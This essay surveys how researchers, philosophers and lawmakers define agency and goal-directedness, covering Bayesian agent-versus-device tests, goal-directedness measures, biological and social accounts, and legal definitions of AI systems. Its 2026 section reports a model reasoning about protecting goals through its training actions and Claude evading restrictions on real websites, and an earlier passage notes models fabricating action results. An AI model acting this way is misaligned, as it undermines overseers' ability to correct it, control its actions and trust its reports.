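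For example, suppose we watch something move around a grid, one square at a time, in any of four directions. We suspect that it is heading for a red square, but we think this unlikely and give it a prior weight of 1/100. Otherwise, we assume it moves at random. The goal hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to one particular move at each step, while random movement gives 0.25 to every move. The thing then makes ten moves, all of them the ones that the goal hypothesis favoured. The odds for the goal are

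(1/100 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>) / (99/100 × 0.25<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 3,700 to 1.

Now suppose we also consider a mechanical rule, such as "go straight on, and turn right at a wall", that gives the same ten moves a probability of 0.9 each. The rule is simpler than the goal, so we give it a prior weight of 1/50. Random movement is still so improbable that we can ignore it. The goal and the rule predicted the moves equally well, so only their prior weights matter, and the odds for the goal fall to 1 to 2. We were almost sure that this was an agent, but after considering another explanation for the same ten moves, we think it probably isn't.

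In the experiments in *Agents and Devices*, the researchers moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four balloons, then compared two explanations of its path. The triangle could be a device, which chose each move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, or an agent, which tried to reach one of the balloons. There were over 100 trillion possible rules for a device. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the results favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to 1.

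On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turn back and go to a different one. The results favoured a device by about a trillion to 1 if every agent had to keep a single goal. Once the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1, so even enormous odds can be misleading if the right hypothesis has been left out.

We could try to avoid this by considering every possible hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal observer who considers every computer program and gives a program that is *ℓ* bits long a prior weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>. Nobody can carry out this calculation. Including every program also blurs the distinction between agents and devices, because a device's program can contain a general-purpose planner. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of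 the planner, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. The researchers suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but someone has to choose the penalty.

Dennett answered the worry that agency depends on who is looking. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He had earlier imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a human body from physics alone, without needing to mention beliefs or desires. Dennett thought they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless movements of the fingers or vocal cords. Someone who knows what the stockbroker wants can predict the purchase without knowing which movements the stockbroker will make.

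On this view, a system can have both a mechanical explanation and a goal. In the grid example, the goal still predicts the moves far better than chance after someone thinks of the rule. The odds fell only because Orseau and colleagues' method treats "agent" and "device" as competing hypotheses, so any predictive success for one counts against the other. Dennett's criterion doesn't do this, which makes it more stable, but it also excludes less. He was happy to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, even though its mechanism is well understood.

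### Would it behave differently?

The goal and the mechanical rule both fit the same ten moves, but we could distinguish them by moving the red square. A system heading for the square should change course, while one that only turns right at walls should not. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition on this kind of experiment in *Discovering Agents*, proposing that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

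This excludes some systems that do the right thing by accident. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method based only on actual behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues', might classify the rock as an agent.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it should go right. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to find out, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.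 It will also go left if we keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

The researchers' procedure changes one such fact at a time and records which changes alter the mouse's choice. The procedure can also distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

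To test whether a thermostat is an agent, we could rewire the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room got cold, making the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would adapt to a change only if someone retrained them.

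A coding agent is different because it can often adapt without retraining. If a command stops working and the error message shows why, the agent will usually try something else. So it can pass an unchanged test from 2022 that its authors expected most trained systems of the time to fail.

The result can depend on which change we try, though. A robot vacuum that maps a room will find a new route if we move the sofa, but it will probably drive into a wall if we swap the wires to its wheels. The result can also depend on which variables we include in the model. Some learning systems have an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of such a system, because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic is trained to predict accurately,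 but it finds only one in a coarser model.

Two later papers adapt this definition for AI systems. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a profile of how a system generates its actions, how well it represents their outcomes, and how it adapts when the outcomes change. The paper rates a thermostat "none" on the last two. It rates a language model below a self-driving car, on the grounds that the language model has only correlations between prompts and responses, while the car has a model of what steering and braking do. That rating seems too low for a coding agent, which can run a program, see that it fails and change the line responsible.

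In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) says that an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals (the intentional stance), and to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards these two conditions as essentially equivalent because robust adaptation suggests a rich model of how the world works, which makes talk of beliefs more plausible. But the thermostat seems to meet the first condition without the second, since its owner may find it useful to think that it wants the room at 20 degrees, although it can't adapt to a rewired heater.

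### Measuring the pull of the cheese

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. We calculate it in three steps:

- Choose something the system might be trying to get, such as cheese.
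- For every level of success, from hopeless to perfect, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming that anything with a goal must be good at reaching it.
- See which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does, and compare its predictions with guessing.

If there are *n* possible actions, the score for one decision is the average of ln *q* − ln(1/*n*), where *q* is the probability that the best of these behaviours gives to the action the system takes.

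Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give this score a minus sign. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets the cheese, its score is always 0.

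The scores for separate decisions add up, so ten choices like the mouse's can score at most 6.9. A coding agent that makes thousands of decisions in a day could outscore a perfect mouse without being more single-minded. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of *evidence* that a system is pursuing a goal, and longer tasks provide more evidence.

Easier goals produce lower scores. The researchers tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, using the best possible behaviour for each goal. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and fell to 21.4 when they added a second square, because more ways of behaving would then succeed.

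The researchers then had an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The scores stayed between about 32 and 35 even when the real goal covered four squares, because the best behaviour was to head for the nearest one. That behaviour therefore looked like strong evidence of a narrower goal than the one they had set.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this sort of problem is very general. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. They also consider two mice that can watch each other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be anticipating that. Calculating the best behaviour soon becomes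 impractical. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their objections are weaker. They argue that if there is no cheese, every behaviour is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, which seems right if the score measures evidence. We can also settle some questions about what the mouse wants by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with other food. But we can't try every replacement, and some descriptions of the goal will always be untested.

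The choice of goal matters even more for language models. If the goal can be about a system's own actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score, since we can invent a goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. We have to choose a goal about something the text affects, such as whether a program runs. If we choose badly, we may get a low score for a system that is intently pursuing something else.

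### Is agency relative to a frame?

Each of these methods requires its user to supply a list of hypotheses, a set of variables or a possible goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that applying any of these four conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

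The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the problem with boundaries using a person who explores a room with a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or part of the room. For the source of an action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that whether we find an agent depends on which variables we include.

Goals raise a different difficulty, because we can find a goal for anything that behaves at all. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to exclude goals like that, such as Dennett's requirement that a goal help us predict what the system does. Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change, as it did for the matchbox machine MENACE.

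The table applies this to a thermostat.

| Condition | A frame on which the thermostat is an agent | A frame on which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The sensor, the dial and the switch | The same |
| Source of action | The switch turns the heating on | The cold air and the person who set the dial turn it on |
| Goal | Any goal that predicts its behaviour counts | A goal counts only if it predicts better than a mechanical rule |
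| Adaptation | Switching on and off counts | Only a change in its rule counts |

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. Floridi and Sanders made a similar point about levels of abstraction, but Abel and colleagues connect it to results in reinforcement learning. They leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame for later work.

Their argument shows that we have to choose a frame, but they also call the choice arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Two frames can disagree about a thermostat even if one of them is much better than the other. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and change. A frame that attributes goals to rocks doesn't help anyone predict what rocks will do. Some systems, such as adult humans, may also count as agents in every frame worth using.

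Speed in physics also depends on a frame. A seated passenger on a train is stationary relative to the train and moving relative to the track. This doesn't make speed a matter of opinion, because physicists can convert it from one frame to the other, but nobody has found a way to do the same for judgements about agency. Until someone does, the most useful thing researchers can do is publish their frame with their result. Two researchers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can then check whether they disagree about how it behaves or only about what counts as adapting.

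### Able but not trying

A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't or because it doesn't try very hard, and most measures of goal-directedness confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a goal it has been given. Their measure is

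*G* = (*A* − *R*) / (*F* − *R*),

where *A* is how well the model actually does, *R* is how well it would do by acting at random, and *F* is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and it actually manages 16 cm, then *G* is 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

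The hard part is finding *F*. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, tested the models on each part separately, and simulated how well they would do on the whole task if they performed each part as well as they had separately. The tasks involved stacking up to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers while the program sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with an extract from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these.

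Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. The models were often reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but every model took fewer measurements when estimating height was only one step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

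The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the researchers were measuring something about the models and not just about the tasks. This order differed from the models' ranking by ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building towers it was told to build, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but didn't bring it up to its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

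The low scores may have other explanations. Developers often train models to finish quickly and answer briefly, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing that goal instead. The method also assumes that a model can work out how to combine the parts of a task. The researchers checked the logs and found that the models nearly always took the right approach, though they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The experiment left out models that reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the results of their actions. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

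The measure should stay useful for longer than the scores. A more capable model has a higher *F*, so it has to achieve more to get the same *G*. But *G* doesn't measure agency as a whole. A thermostat does everything it can to keep a room at 20 degrees, so it would presumably get the maximum score.

A model might also use its abilities fully and still fail because it is mistaken about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to test for this. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal in grids that varied in size and number of walls. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

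When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth having.

They then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the numbers inside the model, to find out how the model represented it. The reconstructed maps were about 70% accurate. They were vague about the walls but usually put the goal within a square or two of its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. In these cases the model may have been heading for the goal's position in its internal representation, although its behaviour alone would suggest that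 it had gone off course.

That figure probably overstates how often this happened. There are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes match even an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also usually predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. The researchers attributed this to forcing each map to show a single goal position when the model's own representation was blurred, and the match improved once they allowed several. To test whether the model was using the map, they also tried to change its moves by altering the numbers inside the model. Altering a single layer where they had read the map didn't change the moves, so the network may have found information that the model contains but doesn't use in that form.

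## Could a definition exclude AI whatever its capabilities?

A system that keeps getting better at pursuing goals will eventually pass any test of how well it pursues them. Some philosophers and social scientists think such tests measure the wrong thing. They define agency by how a system keeps itself in existence, where its goals come from or who holds it to account, and a program can fail all of these criteria however well it works. If they are right, AI could become ever more capable without anyone having to revise their definitions.

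### Agents that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started from what earlier definitions had in common. Those definitions, including ones by Maes, Russell and Norvig, and Franklin and Graesser, roughly describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Barandiaran and his colleagues objected that this leaves "system", "doing" and "goals" unexplained, and proposed a condition to explain each.

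They call the condition that an agent must be a system "individuality". An office worker can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a unit. A robot's parts are bolted together, but their unity still depends on the designer finding it useful to treat them as one thing. A living cell, by contrast, constantly produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The three researchers think an agent must mark itself off in this way, because otherwise an observer has to say where it ends. That observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to define their boundary, and so on without end.

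An agent must also be a source of what happens between it and its environment, which they call interactional asymmetry. They considered requiring it to supply the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They also considered measuring statistical influence, but someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as someone who falls off it. They settled on the ability to change the conditions of the interaction:

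d*S*/d*t* = *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* are symmetrical, and the asymmetry comes from the equation for *p*, a condition in *Q* that the agent changes during a period *T*. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground, then changes the conditions to those of free fall by jumping.

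The condition on goals, called normativity, requires a system to act according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, for example, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A cell's norms come from its precarious existence, because it falls apart unless certain reactions keep happening.

The table simplifies some of their examples.

| Case | Is it a self-made individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norms? | Is it acting as an agent? |
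|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to one interaction at a time, so a person with a tremor is still an agent when making tea.

The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network adjusts its exchanges with its environment in ways that help keep it going. A thermostat doesn't qualify, since it can lie in a drawer for years without falling apart. A robot vacuum returns to its charger, which resembles feeding, but it doesn't make or repair its parts, and a flat battery doesn't destroy it.

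Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the network could consist of something other than chemical reactions, such as habits that sustain one another. Under their definition, an artificial system could therefore become an agent by maintaining itself, but not by getting better at chess or programming. They call the definition a proposal that they may have to revise after further research.

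### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar language models and concludes that these models are not agents. Some of its reasons apply to almost all software, and others only to the chatbots of that time.

The argument about individuality applies to almost all software. People build a language model, run its servers and decide when to switch it off, and nothing the model writes keeps it in existence. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, since the hardware works the same way whatever it calculates. This is all still true of a coding agent.

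Some parts of Barandiaran and Almendros's argument about norms have held up better than others. It is still true that a language model is not at risk of falling apart if it does a task badly, and that its developers chose the measure of error that guided its training. But Barandiaran and Almendros also pointed out that chatbots didn't notice their own mistakes unless a user asked about them. A coding agent now runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault without anyone's help. They could answer that the program failed by the user's standards and not by the agent's own. This is consistent, but it means that the chatbots' failure to notice their mistakes was never good evidence for their view.

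Progress in AI has weakened the argument about asymmetry more than the others. Barandiaran and Almendros described ChatGPT as reactive, because a prompt sets it off and it passively produces the next output. They compared it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on his own notes and photographs. They granted that memory, planning and tools let a model partly escape this by changing the conditions that shape its later outputs. But they doubted that such systems could go far without people to catch their errors, and imagined a cake going badly wrong despite 98% accuracy. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 35 steps without a mistake. Coding agents get much further because they correct many of their own mistakes.

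Barandiaran and Almendros called ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They thought such systems had intelligence without agency, reversing Luciano Floridi's description of them as agency without intelligence. According to Facal, Barandiaran took the same view at the symposium in May 2026. Language models had improved greatly by then, but not at maintaining themselves, so the main reason for this view had not changed.

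Another speaker there, Clémence Bergerot, applied almost the same conditions but reached a milder conclusion, finding rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-seeking in systems trained by reinforcement learning, even though designers fix the boundary and the reward. People who agree on the conditions can therefore still disagree about how strictly to apply them.

Suppose a coding agent had to earn the money for its own servers, and the company running it would delete it if the money ran out. Its work would pay for the computing that made the work possible, so neither could continue without the other. To survive, it would also have to adjust how it dealt with customers. Other people would still make its chips and electricity, but animals don't make their own oxygen either. Barandiaran and colleagues could object that a stored model needs no upkeep of the kind a cell membrane needs.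 If they accepted the example, two identical programs could differ in agency because only one had to pay its own bills and so had something to lose. That sounds odd, but it follows from their definition.

### Goals of its own

Other critics focus less on metabolism than on who sets the goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also take a bacterium as an example of basic agency, because it constantly adjusts its behaviour to survive. They argue that current AI lacks even this much agency because it optimises outcomes that people specified in advance, and so only appears to have goals. They reach this conclusion using interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, the same three criteria that Floridi and Sanders used to argue that machines could be agents.

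Their claim that language models can't adapt to new contexts is out of date, since a coding agent can change its plan when a command fails. Their point about goals could still hold, but that depends on what makes a goal an agent's own.

Basic agency can't require an agent to have chosen its goal, because no bacterium chose to look for sugar. Nor can it require an agent to be able to question and revise its goal, because that would exclude babies as well as bacteria. Formosa and colleagues do require critical reflection, but for a higher level they call autonomous agency, where people act on values that are authentically theirs. They compare current AI to someone who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed values from it. Such a person may lack full autonomy but is still an agent, so the comparison doesn't help show that AI lacks *basic* agency.

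Employees are agents even when they pursue goals that their managers assign, so an agent's goals don't have to be its own in the sense that nobody else assigned them. We would normally add that employees have their own reasons for going along, such as needing the wages, but then we would have to ask where those reasons came from.

Jeff Sebo's warning against stricter standards for AI than for humans applies to definitions that exclude AI because its goals come from outside. Nobody chooses to like sweet food or to fear falling, and most people get their first language and many of their values from whoever raised them. If goals with an outside origin didn't count, humans would have very few. Facal reports that Sebo also distinguished three kinds of agency. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting, a second kind involves beliefs and desires, and rational agency involves the ability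 to revise those beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Requiring a machine to choose its own goals before it counts as a minimal agent would be a stricter standard than the one we apply to dogs.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which is mainly about consciousness, responds to arguments of this kind. Training adjusts numbers in a machine that already exists to reduce an error that somebody else defined. An embryo builds itself, including the boundary through which it takes in energy. On this view, an organism's drives are part of what it is, whereas an AI's goal is "an imposed calculation".

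The contrast between inherent and imposed goals is less clear than it sounds. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it produced animals that want food and warmth. Training could similarly produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. Animals still differ from programs in that an animal dies if it never finds food, while a program isn't harmed by never finishing its task. Sebo's reply therefore answers the requirement that goals have the right origin, but not the requirement that the system have something at stake. Anyone who insists on the second requirement is relying on the biological account.

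### What models did in 2026

The recent behaviour of AI models makes it harder to describe them as simply pursuing the goals they were given. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, the safety laboratory Apollo Research (2026) found that the Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A post on the forum LessWrong, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, notes that models sometimes describe these successors as future versions of themselves.

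Someone who thinks AI can have its own goals will point out that nobody asked GLM-5.3 to protect anything. Acting now so that later versions keep the same goals also looks a little like self-maintenance, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow for networks that aren't made of chemicals. A critic can reply that the model was guarding what it took to be someone else's goals, and that it wouldn't have fallen apart if it had failed. Barandiaran and Almendros explain such text by a model's training on purposeful human writing, which they think gives its output the structure of purpose without giving the model any purposes.

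Timaite and Castelle criticise experiments in which researchers tell a model that it wants something and then report that it deceives people to get it. They think these researchers assume the agency they claim to find. Their criticism is weaker against Apollo's finding, because the model raised the subject without being asked to.

Also in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. The LessWrong post suggests that in recent incidents models may have known the consequences but given them little weight when deciding what to do.

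These cases are awkward for Formosa and colleagues. If people set both the task and the restriction, a system that evades the restriction to finish the task is not just doing what they specified. Critics can say that the goal still came from outside because training rewarded finishing tasks, but "rigid boundaries" still describes the system's behavior poorly. A disobedient program is not evidence against the biological account, which implies nothing about whether programs will obey restrictions.

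### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle think something is an agent when people treat it as answerable for what it does, so the decisive condition lies outside the system. They take from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman the idea that agency involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, accept it as a right, or expect it as a duty.

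This is why Timaite and Castelle reject talk of "increasing agency". Software can become more flexible without anyone holding it to account, just as a driver can improve with practice without any change to their licence. Still, some licences cover more than others, and Timaite and Castelle say that California has both granted and revoked a limited licence of this kind for self-driving cars. If people held one system answerable for more of its conduct than another, it would be natural to say that the first had more agency, even on Timaite and Castelle's account.

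They support their view with a study of AI researchers' definitions. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent", followed citations backwards and forwards, selected a few definitions that seemed typical, and checked each for the elements of flexibility and accountability. All six definitions they tabulated from the 1990s, including those of Maes, Russell and Norvig, and Franklin and Graesser, covered controlling and designing behaviour. Only one, from Cristiano Castelfranchi in 1994, included any kind of accountability. Castelfranchi thought agents have social obligations, such as returning a favour.

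Since Timaite and Castelle picked the definitions as examples, the study can't show how rare accountability was in the field. Some of their scores are debatable too. Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion of an agent mentions obligation, but Timaite and Castelle gave it no credit for accountability, perhaps because they thought a program can represent an obligation without anyone holding it to one. The study does show that several influential researchers left accountability out. Timaite and Castelle conclude that these researchers' notion of agency was incoherent, but the researchers may have been defining something else. Russell and Norvig, for instance, only wanted a tool for analysing systems.

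A more basic objection is that people can be wrong about who is an agent. At the May symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel warned that as chatbots become harder to distinguish from people, we may begin to suspect that the people we talk to aren't agents. Suppose a man mistakes a woman for a bot and ignores her complaint. A crude version of the social account implies that she has stopped being an agent, at least for him, even though she is still one.

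Timaite and Castelle could reply that an attribution has to fit a shared practice, not just one person's impression, and that the man is mistaken because her friends, her employer and the courts all hold her answerable. That reply deals with individual mistakes, but a whole society can be mistaken too. If everyone treated some group of adults as property and never asked them to explain themselves, those adults would still make plans and act on reasons.

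The regress that Barandiaran and colleagues described is also a problem for this account. If something is an agent only because other agents recognise it as one, it seems there must have been a first agent with no other agent to recognise it. A defender could say that people recognise one another all at once, much as they give money its value by all accepting it. But money doesn't have to recognise anything, whereas people have to judge what others do and respond when others judge them. This takes abilities that they can't get just by being recognised.

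Timaite and Castelle come close to admitting this when they explain why holding current AI to account seems absurd. They ask whether we would blame a program that can't learn from blame, trust its explanation of what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return. If a system did learn from criticism and explain itself accurately, people would have more reason to hold it accountable, though its capabilities wouldn't make it accountable. Conversely, a court could hold today's coding agents accountable without any change to their code. Timaite and Castelle accept that talk of AI agency would make sense once people consistently held such systems to account or the law did.

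### Right, or just safe from the evidence?

An experiment alone can't refute a definition. But we can ask whether researchers could tell that a system meets the definition, and whether any finding would give the definition's supporters a reason to change it.

Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that researchers could apply to a simulation almost automatically, without knowing what its variables stand for. Researchers could tell from the dynamics alone where the agent ends, what its norms are and whether it is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues admit they haven't achieved this. One obstacle is that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as part of the agent or its environment, and the asymmetry may depend on that choice. Abel and colleagues found similar choices in other definitions of agency.

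In 2024, Barandiaran and Almendros asked whether a system could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency, and called the question fundamental. Coding agents now complete long tasks, so either they have genuine agency or long tasks don't require it. Barandiaran and Almendros can consistently say that long tasks don't require agency, but then knowing that a machine isn't an agent does little to help predict what it can do.

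The biological definition has been stable because AI has improved at something the definition doesn't cover, though an AI might one day meet it. Barandiaran and Almendros leave room for a "genuine digital agency", which an engineer could aim for by building a machine that produces and repairs itself. They also suggest that the lack of such agency may be a safety feature, since a system that can create its own norms might rebel against ours.

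The own-goals condition is harder to defend. If its supporters dismiss every sign of a goal in a machine as mimicry, no behaviour could count against them, which is close to monster-barring. Formosa and colleagues partly avoid this by allowing that future systems might have basic agency, even without consciousness. But they rely heavily on words such as "genuine" and "authentic", and to apply these to machines we would need a test of authenticity that people could also pass.

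The social account is the easiest to test, since researchers can observe whom people blame and read what courts decide. It is also the least stable, because a single ruling could make a coding agent count as an agent, and the same system could count as one in France but not in Germany.

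## How do laws and safety policies plan for revision?

Courts will apply today's AI laws to systems nobody has built yet. Judges can't wait for philosophers to agree on what an agent is, and companies need to know in advance whether a rule covers their software. The people who draft these rules have allowed for change in several ways, and some of their attempts are old enough to evaluate.

### Leaving it to the courts

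The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that removed doubts about contracts made by computer. Forty-nine US states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that can start a transaction, or respond to another party's electronic messages or actions, without a person reviewing each step. In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the state's version of a key section, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

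The definition doesn't require learning or planning, so it covers both a bookshop's website from 1999 and a coding agent that rents its own servers. The drafters' official comment calls an electronic agent a tool, and explains that people are generally responsible for the results of using a tool because it has "no independent volition of its own". But it adds that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", perhaps by learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. In that case, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

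This has worked well in one respect, since lawyers can apply a 27-year-old definition to today's AI shopping agents. But the comment doesn't explain what should follow if a court decides that a program acts autonomously. If users are responsible because their tools have no volition, a program with some volition would weaken the case for holding its user to the contract. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) bases the user's responsibility on the decision to deploy the system to make deals, which is a better reason because it still applies however much the software improves.

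The act defines "electronic agent" only for its own purposes, so it wouldn't settle what the parties to the 1990 contract meant when they made a firm liable for its "agents".

### Words broad enough to last

Another method is to choose wording general enough to cover new systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The first version covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The revision dropped "human-defined", because a system can also have implicit objectives or learn new ones. The OECD's example was ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback. The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covered text and image generators.

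The OECD also reworded the part about autonomy, which had described AI systems as designed to "operate with varying levels of autonomy". That phrase might suggest that a single system's autonomy goes up and down, but the OECD had only meant that some systems are more autonomous than others. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 otherwise follows the OECD closely but uses the old phrase. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs.

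The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "varying levels" of autonomy so broadly that the phrase excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system is autonomous enough even if a person types in the input, as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The ability to adapt is optional, because the Act says "may". The definition therefore excludes ordinary software mainly through the word "infers", and the Act's preamble adds that systems running only on rules written by people should not count.

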